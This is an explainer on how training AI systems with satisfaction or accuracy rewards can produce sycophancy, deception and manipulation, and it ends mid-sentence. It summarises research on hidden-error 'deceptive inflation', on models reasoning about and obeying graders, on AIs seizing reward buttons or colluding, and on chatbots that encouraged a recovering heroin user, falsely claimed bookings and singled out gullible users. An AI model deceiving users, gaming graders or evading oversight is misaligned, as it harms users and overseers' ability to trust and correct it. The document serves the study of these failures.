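# How rewarding an AI for satisfying or accurate answers can teach it to deceive

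## How an AI is trained on rewards for its answers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI systems like ChatGPT and Claude partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the system so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. The score can be a *satisfaction signal*, which is the user's own report of being pleased, such as a thumbs-up. It can also be an *accuracy reward*, given for answers that a person, an answer key or later events show to be correct. Either score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, which is an answer that is true and helps the user. An AI can sometimes raise the score without giving such an answer, by leaving the user with a false belief, influencing the event the question was about, or steering the user toward easier questions.

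Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves sleep, and researchers have run only a few small trials, with mixed results. An honest answer would be something like "possibly a little, but the evidence is weak".

### Reward, policy and episode

The product is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Such a model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name followed by loosely related facts and web clutter. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave only the president's name and years in office.

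Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a *grader* scores the system's answers with a number called the *reward*. The grader can be a paid rater, a user pressing a button, or another program. The system's *policy* is its learned way of turning questions into answers, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Asked about the supplement, the system might give the cautious answer nine times in ten and a glowing endorsement one time in ten.

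In each round of training, the model produces several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens in the higher-scoring answers more probable. Lambert explains that the reward usually applies to the answer as a whole. A false sentence in a high-scoring answer is therefore rewarded along with the rest.

An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards. In general form, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

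$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does there, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For chatbots the episode is often a single question with a single answer, so $T=1$ and the sum shrinks to one reward. Developers can also train on whole conversations, and then an early answer can earn credit for what the user says later. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Truth enters only so far as the grader rewards it.

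### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nobody can write a program that recognises a good answer to the supplement question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the reward from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system of three parts.

First, a human rater reads two replies to the same question and picks the one they think is better. Suppose one reply says the evidence for a supplement is weak, while the other says the supplement is very effective and adds a pleasant bedtime routine. A rater who has never looked at the trials may well pick the second.

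Next, developers train a *reward model*, which predicts the raters' choices and then does the grading in their place. The standard version gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to pick either one. If the scores differ by one point, raters should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices that raters made. The resulting model reflects the raters' preferences, including the mistaken ones.

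Finally, developers train the policy against the reward model, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the trained policy's probabilities differ from the starting policy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The policy that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever its score. Suppose the glowing endorsement starts at 10% and the cautious answer at 90%, and the endorsement scores two points higher. The endorsement then rises to about 45% with $\beta=1$ and about 86% with $\beta=0.5$.

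*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits RLHF with significant gains in truthfulness as well as helpfulness, so it would be wrong to conclude that it mainly teaches overselling. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single plain sentence of advice, and the other is an organised plan that ends by suggesting a clinician if the trouble persists. He says that RLHF produces the warmth and polish of modern answers. But he also calls the reward at best a proxy, which leaves the process prone to over-optimisation. Past some point, the model being trained keeps scoring higher on the reward model while getting worse at what people wanted from it.

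### Answers that a program can check

Some questions do have an answer key. If the user asks how many milligrams two 250-milligram tablets contain, a program can compare the reply with 500. Training on checks like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is used mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can match a final number or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such rewards wherever a developer can get them. The check takes very little computation and returns the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation, and the AI being trained can find and exploit its errors. The paper also acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way. The supplement question can't be either, apart from details such as whether a trial named in the answer exists.

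An AI grader can also score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that may include both easily checked facts, such as whether the answer gives the size of the trials, and matters of judgement, such as whether its tone suits the strength of the evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the researchers trained the grader itself. Several leading models scored sample answers independently, and the researchers used the median score for each criterion as the grader's target. Using the median limits the effect of one model's mistake, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the models share.

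### What developers use in 2026

Leading developers mix these methods. The clearest accounts come from companies that publish their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a long stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and finished with a round that combined checkable rewards with reward models of human preference. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers trained a set of specialist models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, then used them all to teach one final model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

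The makers of ChatGPT and Claude disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for use in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model mentions outside workers who do "preference selection". The card also states that this later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's written constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, and it lists changes to the grading among its alignment improvements. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed material from users and human trainers among the training data. In these documents, neither company states how much of the reward comes from preferences and how much from checks.

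### Mistakes, sycophancy, deception and manipulation

An answer about the supplement can be bad in several ways, which differ partly in the words and partly in how the AI became likely to produce them.

Suppose the AI writes "People who took it fell asleep twenty minutes sooner" because an article in its training text misreported a trial that found a difference of two minutes. The answer is an honest mistake, and being false did not increase its reward.

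*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. For example, if a user says they just bought a year's supply of a supplement, a sycophantic AI might answer, "Great choice, you clearly know what your body needs."

*Deception* here means causing someone to believe something false through an output that the AI chose, or that training reinforced, because the false belief earns reward. For example, an AI that says "Several large trials have confirmed that it works" is deceptive if no such trials exist and training made it likely to say this because users who believed it gave better ratings. This definition is broader than the everyday one because it doesn't require conscious intent.

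*Manipulation* is influencing a person's beliefs, wishes or choices in ways that bypass their judgement. Here too, the AI does it because it earns reward. "Every night you put this off does more damage, and people who care about their families start tonight" works through fear and guilt, and gives the user no evidence to weigh. An AI can also manipulate someone without saying anything false, for example by repeating a true but frightening statistic at the right moment.

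The categories overlap. If flattery convinces the user that the pills work, and training reinforced it for that reason, it is both sycophantic and deceptive. A reader also can't always classify a single answer, since the sentence about large trials could be an honest mistake. A pattern over many answers is better evidence. There is no particular reason for mistakes unrelated to the reward to favour what the grader likes, so if an AI's errors nearly always favour the welcome answer, something other than honest error may explain them.

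Anthropic found a surprising number of instances in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This is more than a factual error, because the model misrepresented its confidence. Whether it counts as deception depends on whether training favoured the confident tone because it made readers believe the answer, and the finding alone does not show this.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

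People who worry about reward and deception often run together three claims.

One claim is that *a deceptive policy would score highest*. This claim is about the reward and the grader, so researchers can assess it before training any system. If users give better ratings when they believe an answer rests on large trials, and nobody checks, then a policy that invents trials will score higher than one that admits the evidence is weak. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a news report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the general point that when a score misses what researchers want, a model can do well on the test and still not behave as they hoped.

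Another is that *training finds such a policy*, which it may not. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces at least occasionally, so a deceptive trick with a starting probability of one in a billion will probably never come up. The penalty for drift may keep the policy from changing enough, and being clear and polite may be an easier way to raise the score. But training can arrive at a moderately deceptive policy without coming near the highest score.

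The most ambitious claim is that *the trained system wants the reward*, meaning that it represents the reward internally as something to obtain and picks its answers to that end. But a policy can overstate the evidence for a supplement out of habit, because training made such sentences likely, without representing a grader at all. If the grading changed, a system that wanted the reward and knew of the change would adjust its answers at once, whereas a habit would persist until further training gradually removed it.

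Some evidence bears on this last claim but doesn't prove it. OpenAI measures "metagaming", which is when a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company reserves the stricter term "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to show. The metagaming measure covers only what the model writes down, and a model can reason about a grader, even accurately, without caring about the grade.

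Deception in the sense above requires only that training reinforced an answer because it caused a false belief, whether or not the system wants anything.

### Why restricting an AI to answers looked safe

Long before chatbots were common, writers on AI safety discussed the *oracle*, an AI restricted to answering questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes a superintelligent system that cannot act in the world. The appeal is that an oracle can discuss a supplement but cannot order it, so a person decides whether to act on each answer. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines physical confinement, ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, and the psychological weaknesses an oracle could exploit in the people who talk to it. It cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs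 that are free to act.

Critics doubted that the restriction achieves much. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an oracle already pursues a goal when it picks correct beliefs out of the many incorrect ones, and that more computing power would serve that goal, so the oracle would have reason to seize resources. His argument moves quickly from a process that selects correct answers to a system that wants them and schemes to get them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, argued that proposals for oracles are either unsafe or as hard to carry out as building an AI that shares human values. The underlying worry applies even to an oracle that doesn't scheme, because people act on its answers and those answers therefore affect the world.

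Suppose the restriction holds and the developer only wants to reward good answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who also warned about AIs motivated by human rewards, held that informative accuracy is itself hard to define. In the case of the supplement, a reward for truth alone favours empty answers such as "It may help some people", which is true of almost anything sold in a pharmacy. A complete answer would include the data from every trial, and no user would read it. A useful answer has to leave things out, and some omissions mislead. For example, "People who took it fell asleep sooner than people who did not" can be true when the difference was two minutes, but a tired reader will take it to mean that the supplement cures sleeplessness.

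A grader could instead base the reward on what the user believes after reading the answer. Someone must then decide which beliefs count and how much the answer may simplify. Even a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, needs a rule for scoring that answer.

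## A button for "highly satisfied"

The simplest satisfaction signal is a button under each answer labelled "highly satisfied". The AI gets a reward of 1 if the user presses it and 0 otherwise. The user, who presumably knows best what they wanted, does all the grading, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

The button is weak mostly because users press it after reading an answer, usually before they could find out whether it was right. Someone who asks whether a supplement improves sleep decides within a minute whether to press the button. Checking the answer would take weeks, and even then they wouldn't know how they would have slept without the pills. So the press depends on what the user believes about the answer, and two answers that leave the user equally convinced and pleased earn the same reward, even if only one is true.

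Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, made the general point. If the quantity that an AI maximises includes something the user does, the developer has in effect told the AI to optimise the user. There are several ways to get someone to press a button:

- The AI can give a better answer. It finds the trials and explains that people fell asleep two minutes sooner, and the user presses because they learned something.
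- It can flatter. "Most people never think to ask about the evidence" costs nothing to write. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 that had become too flattering.
- It can sound surer than the evidence allows. "Yes, it works" is more satisfying to read than "possibly a little".
- It can hide faults. If the AI failed to open two of the three trials it cites, a user who doesn't know this can't hold it against the answer.
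- It can put pressure on the user, for instance by writing that it may not be able to help again without a press.
- It can take control of the button. An AI with access to the user's browser could click the button itself or alter the file that records the clicks.

A strict oracle, which can only answer questions, couldn't take control of the button directly. But training can find flattery, false confidence, concealment and pressure by chance, because they require only text, which the policy already produces. Better answers are harder to find, and for some questions none is available because nobody has done the research.

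### When a confident falsehood pays

Take a question to which the AI's honest answer is "I am not sure", and say that users press half the time when they read that. A confident falsehood gets a press 90% of the time unless the user catches it, in which case it gets nothing. If users catch 20% of such falsehoods, the average rewards are

$$\text{honest: } 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{false: } (1-0.2)\times 0.9 = 0.72$$

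These figures are only an illustration, but they make it possible to ask how vigilant users would have to be. Let $h$ be the chance of a press for the honest answer, $q$ the chance of a press for a lie that the user doesn't catch, and $c$ the share of lies that users catch. The developer might also deduct $k$ points for each lie that a user catches. Lying then pays as long as

$$q(1-c)-kc>h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c<\frac{q-h}{q+k}$$

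With no deduction, lying earns less than honesty on average only if users catch more than about 44% of lies. A one-point deduction lowers that threshold to about 21%. This is a large improvement, but users in the example catch only 20% of lies, so a lie still earns 0.52 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest answer.

A much bigger deduction would discourage lies more strongly, but it would also penalize true answers more, because users sometimes make false accusations. At five points, the threshold is only about 7%. But if 5% of users wrongly report a true but unwelcome answer as a lie, the five-point deduction lowers that answer's average reward by a quarter of a point. The policy would then learn to avoid unwelcome truths as well as lies.

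Average catch rates can also mislead. Suppose users can look up the answers to half the questions and catch 90% of lies there, but can't look up the other half and catch 10%. The average is 50%, which is above the 44% threshold. But a policy that can distinguish the two kinds of question earns 0.81 by lying when users can't check and 0.09 by lying when they can, so it does best by lying about the questions users can't check and answering the rest honestly.

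How far training would push a real system toward the falsehood depends partly on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the system starts out giving the falsehood 10% of the time and the honest answer 90% of the time, the gap of 0.22 in average reward raises the falsehood to about 50% with $\beta=0.1$ and to about 90% with $\beta=0.05$.

The user also has to catch the lie before pressing the button. Someone who finds out a month later that the trials never existed has already pressed it. A developer could let users withdraw a press, or could delay the reward. Both would raise $c$, but only for lies that users eventually discover. The other way to close the gap is to raise $h$, which means changing what users like. If users pressed the button 72% of the time after reading "I am not sure", the lie in the example would have no advantage.

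### What the person pressing cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the worry about hidden faults in a theorem. It studies RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what the AI did. One of its examples is ChatGPT, which reads web pages that the user never sees. OpenAI's policy still allows the company to train on the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

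In the simplest case Lang and colleagues describe, an AI has to install a graphics driver and a software package called CUDA, and the human sees only a log. The AI can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the failure doesn't appear in the log. The human has to guess whether the AI skipped CUDA or tried, failed and hid the error. If the human thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the AI to hide errors. They calculated how suspicious the human has to be before the AI switches to installing CUDA with ordinary logging, and their simulations matched the calculation.

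The general version needs some notation. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ the part the human saw, and $G(s)$ how good the result really was for the human. The human has a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about what might have happened given what they saw. The value that the human would estimate is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ under a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The developer wants a high $J$, but the human's choices carry information only about $G_{\text{obs}}$, so ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. $\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ is the average amount by which the human overestimates the result, counting zero when they don't, and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it.

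Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best for the human:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the human overestimates more ($\bar E^{+}$ is higher), and the policy looks better ($J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher).
- *Overjustification*: the human underestimates less ($\bar E^{-}$ is lower), but the policy is really worse ($J$ is lower).

Hiding the error messages is deceptive inflation. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead describes the work in detail for the whole hour. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student gets less help.

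The theorem is that if RLHF's favourite policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not RLHF's favourite, then RLHF's favourite shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

because the gap between how good things look and how good they are is just overestimation minus underestimation. RLHF's favourite has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which can only happen if $\bar E^{+}$ went up or $\bar E^{-}$ went down. If $\bar E^{+}$ went up, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if $\bar E^{-}$ went down, it meets the definition of overjustification.

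None of this refers to what the AI intends. Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that they deliberately chose a definition based on trial and error, which makes no claim about the AI's mental processes. He compared the failures to his own childhood tactics when his parents asked him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Walking through the living room with the broom so that his parents would see him working, while they were trying to watch television, was overjustification.

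Filan pointed out that, because the definition leaves out intent, whether a policy counts as deceptive depends partly on how bad the human is at forming beliefs. If a robot opens the refrigerator and the human somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, the robot has increased the human's overestimate without doing anything we would normally call deceptive. Emmons replied that the definition fits best when optimisation produced the policy. If opening refrigerators doesn't earn approval, nothing in RLHF would select for it, and if it earns approval by fooling people, calling it deception seems fair. Filan also wondered whether overjustification is so bad, since someone who worries about what an AI is doing might gladly give something up to be over-informed.

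The theorem has limits as a prediction. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the human sees, and it describes the best policy that RLHF could find with unlimited comparisons. It doesn't give the size of the inflation or the chance that training reaches that policy. It also leaves out the AI telling the human how things went, which is what a question-answering AI does, although one could cover this by counting the answer as part of what happened.

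Greater suspicion doesn't reliably help either. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default. A human who takes the missing message to mean that the AI did nothing will reward it for turning on long, detailed logging that the human doesn't want to read. Similarly, users of the satisfaction button who suspect that short answers are lazy could teach the AI to bury "possibly a little, but the evidence is weak" in a page of unnecessary citations.

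Lang and colleagues propose building the human's limited view into the learning process, so that training infers what the human values given what they could see. They tried this on four small cases with a simulated human. It produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck, while ordinary RLHF had failed in all four. The method failed in the fourth case because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the human's choices can't reveal how they would value the two outcomes separately. The method also needs an accurate model of what the human believes on seeing each log, which is easy to write down for a toy example, but nobody knows how to do this for the users of a chatbot.

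### An AI that works for its reward

An AI could also deliberately try to get the button pressed, which is what older writing on AI safety mostly had in mind. Armstrong and two colleagues, including Bostrom, warned in 2012 that an AI motivated by human rewards would turn to social engineering, manipulating the people who give the rewards. Bostrom discussed how to manage such an AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes at length in *Reward button alignment*.

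Bostrom starts with an AI whose final goal is that a certain red button never be pressed. The button can be a dummy made of Play-Doh, as long as the AI believes good behaviour will keep it unpressed. He then replaces the button with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret strings of numbers generated before the AI is built. The AI's motivation system makes it want these tokens. The operators hand them out at a steady rate as long as the AI cooperates and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. Since the AI doesn't know the numbers, it can't make tokens for itself.

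To discourage long-term plotting, Bostrom has the first token give the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. If cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token and rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing everything, cooperating is slightly better. Its expected value is more than $0.99\times0.99=0.9801$ of the remaining satisfaction from the next token alone, while that of rebelling is at most $0.98\times1=0.98$, even if success would bring every later token too.

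Bostrom recognized that the AI might not trust the operators to deliver the reward, and that it would have reason to rebel if this risk were greater than the risk of rebelling. The scheme also assumes that the operators can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest. Tokens protect the reward from theft, but they don't stop a user from handing one over because of a false belief about a supplement. Byrnes adds that the passage is dated, because researchers no longer expect to be able to simply give an AI a final goal. He thinks the core idea could still work through training, perhaps with the keys split among several people, but that tokens would be only marginally better than a button on a wall. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* later proposed a related idea. If an AI has ended up with unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy,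 especially about reward, developers could satisfy them so that escaping their control isn't the AI's best way to get what it wants.

Byrnes analyses a physical button that delivers reward to a future AI, one that learns roughly the way he thinks brains do. He compares each press to a hit of an addictive drug. After a few presses, the AI would want more, and its owner could promise a press in exchange for almost any task. He calls this a terrible plan because a capable enough AI would try to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere. He analyses it anyway, partly because he expects people to be tempted to try it.

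They might be tempted because it could work for a while. In one of Byrnes's examples, the owner gives the AI an account with $100,000 in it and promises to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. But the owner will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, and use that time to look for law-breaking and other "funny business". The owner needs no special skill at supervising AIs, only competent lawyers and accountants. Unlike with the satisfaction button, the reward depends on an event that outsiders can check, and the delay gives lies time to surface. These two changes greatly increase $c$ in the earlier arithmetic.

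Byrnes also considers asking the AI for a better way to make AIs safe, where the owner presses the button if they like the result. The delay helps much less here, because the AI could produce a plan that convinces the owner but doesn't work, and experts already disagree about which plans would work. Two copies of the AI could debate the plan, and the owner could press the button for the more persuasive one. Byrnes finds this idea more interesting than he used to, but he expects the copies to cooperate to get control of the buttons, since both would gain from it. He concludes that it is probably easier for the AI to subvert the arrangement than to solve the problem.

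### Whether a trained system wants the reward

All of this assumes that the AI wants the button pressed. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises his point that a model can consistently act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process, or even having an internal concept of reward.

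If this is right, it weakens the 2012 warning and makes Bostrom's tokens unnecessary, since an AI with no interest in reward has no reason to steal it. It doesn't affect the arithmetic about confident falsehoods or the theorem about partial views, because neither assumes that the AI wants anything.

Byrnes answers the general worry that training could leave an AI wanting "some random weird thing" instead of the press, though he doesn't name Turner. He thinks a button is an unusually easy target because the press is visible and comes immediately before every reward, so the learning process will easily identify it as the thing to want. An abstract aim such as "be helpful" is much harder to instil. For the button to work, he says, the AI must already understand the world fairly well, it must experience some actual presses and see them happen, and its other drives must be weak or switched off.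 In his view, it doesn't need millions of repetitions, for the same reason that a person needs only one delicious meal to return to a restaurant.

A commenter objected that the drug comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one, so a much smarter AI might end up wanting something only loosely related to the button. The reply was that wanting to stop comes from a person's many competing drives, which Byrnes's procedure would have removed.

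Even if Byrnes is right about his imagined AI, his argument transfers poorly to a chatbot. A chatbot usually doesn't see the user press anything. Training adjusts it afterwards, and there is no visible event between the answer and the reward that the learning process could associate with the reward. Byrnes considers a version in which people score the AI's emails behind the scenes while it is paused. He expects that sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself to the AI, although he still doesn't think the plan is safe. Turner's point and Byrnes's reply can therefore both be true of different systems.

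In 2026, OpenAI published two studies relevant to how current models behave. In the earlier one, from March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the company's reasoning model o3 through part of its training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Metagaming, meaning written reasoning about grading and oversight, became more common in tests of both ability and behaviour. In the behaviour tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also increased in a setting where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched more often for the program it supposed was grading it.

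That is evidence that the model represents graders, but not that it obeys them. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In many of the behaviour tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high as before, and the researchers couldn't tell from the written reasoning why the model misbehaved. Critics also dislike the concept. One objection in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong discussion, was that any capable model will reason about where its input came from, so noticing a test is nothing special. A reply there pointed to a more rigorous experiment, which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published in July.

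In that experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested whether changing o3's beliefs about its grader would change its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same saved version of the model on different sets of invented articles and papers. One set implied that graders reward a certain coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and the other set implied the reverse. If the model follows graders, each copy should switch to the style it believes the grader rewards. The two copies should behave much alike if the model ignores graders, or each should use the style it believes the people prefer.

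The saved versions often followed the grader, and on average they did so more as training went on. When the invented documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. So the model had not just become more obedient in general.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish a coding task without it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that implied graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents that implied they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so it already behaved as if finishing the task mattered most.

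This comes close to a direct test of whether a model wants reward or just has a habit. The researchers also checked the method on three copies of an open model, having trained one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a blunter example. A user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and the model returns 4.

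Turner was right that a system can earn reward without representing it, but o3 did represent reward on these tasks late in its training. It still may not have wanted reward for its own sake. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking even if it values the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

It is less clear how much of this remains in the products people use. The versions in the July experiment had no safety training. OpenAI's March study compared o3 before and after that training, with uneven results. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where it fell, the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped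 writing about them. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tentatively took the evidence to mean that training for ability creates a drive toward reward, which safety training undoes "or at least" masks. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's replies.

The experiments also used coding tasks and staged dilemmas, which resemble o3's training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might reason explicitly about graders in such settings but fall back on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat. A satisfaction button would train those habits. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly by training chatbots on simulated thumbs-ups.

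## Experiments with chatbots trained to please simulated users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. They trained it on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users to see whether it would learn to get them in harmful ways. They never instructed it to flatter or deceive anyone.

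Companies that collect thumbs-ups rarely have two rated answers to the same question, which ordinary RLHF needs. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. They repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users in thousands of conversations, each with a new opening situation.
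2. A second language model puts itself in the user's place and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. KTO makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

In three of the four settings, the second model was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the fourth, advice on actions, the researchers switched to GPT-4o-mini because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, about 130,000 in all.

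### What the chatbots learned in four settings

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing | Encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, table or room, when the booking tool always fails | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
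| Advice on actions | Doubts about doing something risky, such as trying cigarettes | Leave out the dangers | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | A question that hints at the user's own views | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The ratings measure how well the training worked, not how often the chatbot did harm, so GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and labelled the problematic ones. Williams and colleagues report that the share of harmful conversations rose sharply, with harmful behaviour appearing within a few rounds of training. The share started higher in the political setting because the original model already tended to agree with users.

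In one therapy conversation, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit and wondered about taking "just a small hit". The trained chatbot called it a great idea. This was extreme sycophancy, endorsing something the user already wanted to do. The booking conversations contain plain deception. In one, a couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant, but the reservation system was down, and the error message included an instruction not to give false information. The chatbot said it had booked the table. Users couldn't see the error message, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned a failure.

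The advice setting is closer to manipulation. A simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot replied that the patient knew their own body best and that one dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped it, came back feeling wonderful and rated the conversation highly. Each episode covers two turns, so training rewards the first reply for the good mood that follows it. In the simulation, users who take the harmful action always have a pleasant experience at first.

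Some of these habits carried over to settings the chatbot had never trained on. A chatbot trained only on advice lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But training on bookings barely changed the ratings in the other settings.

Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They also tried episodes of up to ten turns, expecting these to allow more gradual manipulation, but training became unstable and the chatbots weren't significantly more harmful than with one or two turns. The researchers attribute this to their training method, so a better method might give a different result.

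### Picking out the users who reward harm

In these first runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, where users cannot see the error message, but not for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. So the researchers divided the therapy users into two kinds. "Gameable" users give good ratings when the chatbot endorses what they are tempted to do, while the others give bad ratings for the same reply. Before each conversation, the chatbot read a memory note on the user's history and character. The notes on gameable users described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

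When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot still learned to act harmfully with them and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers gave one such chatbot the same message twice, each time with a different note about the user, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When the note described him as open to feedback, the chatbot praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When it described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the chatbot told him to shout more and said that his wife should be more submissive.

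The paper's average ratings show why this selectiveness pays. A chatbot trained only on gameable users raised its rating from them by 4.31 points, from 4.30 to 8.61. But its rating from the other users fell by 5.37 points, from 6.79 to 1.42. If $p$ is the probability that a particular user is gameable, the harmful manner earns more on average when

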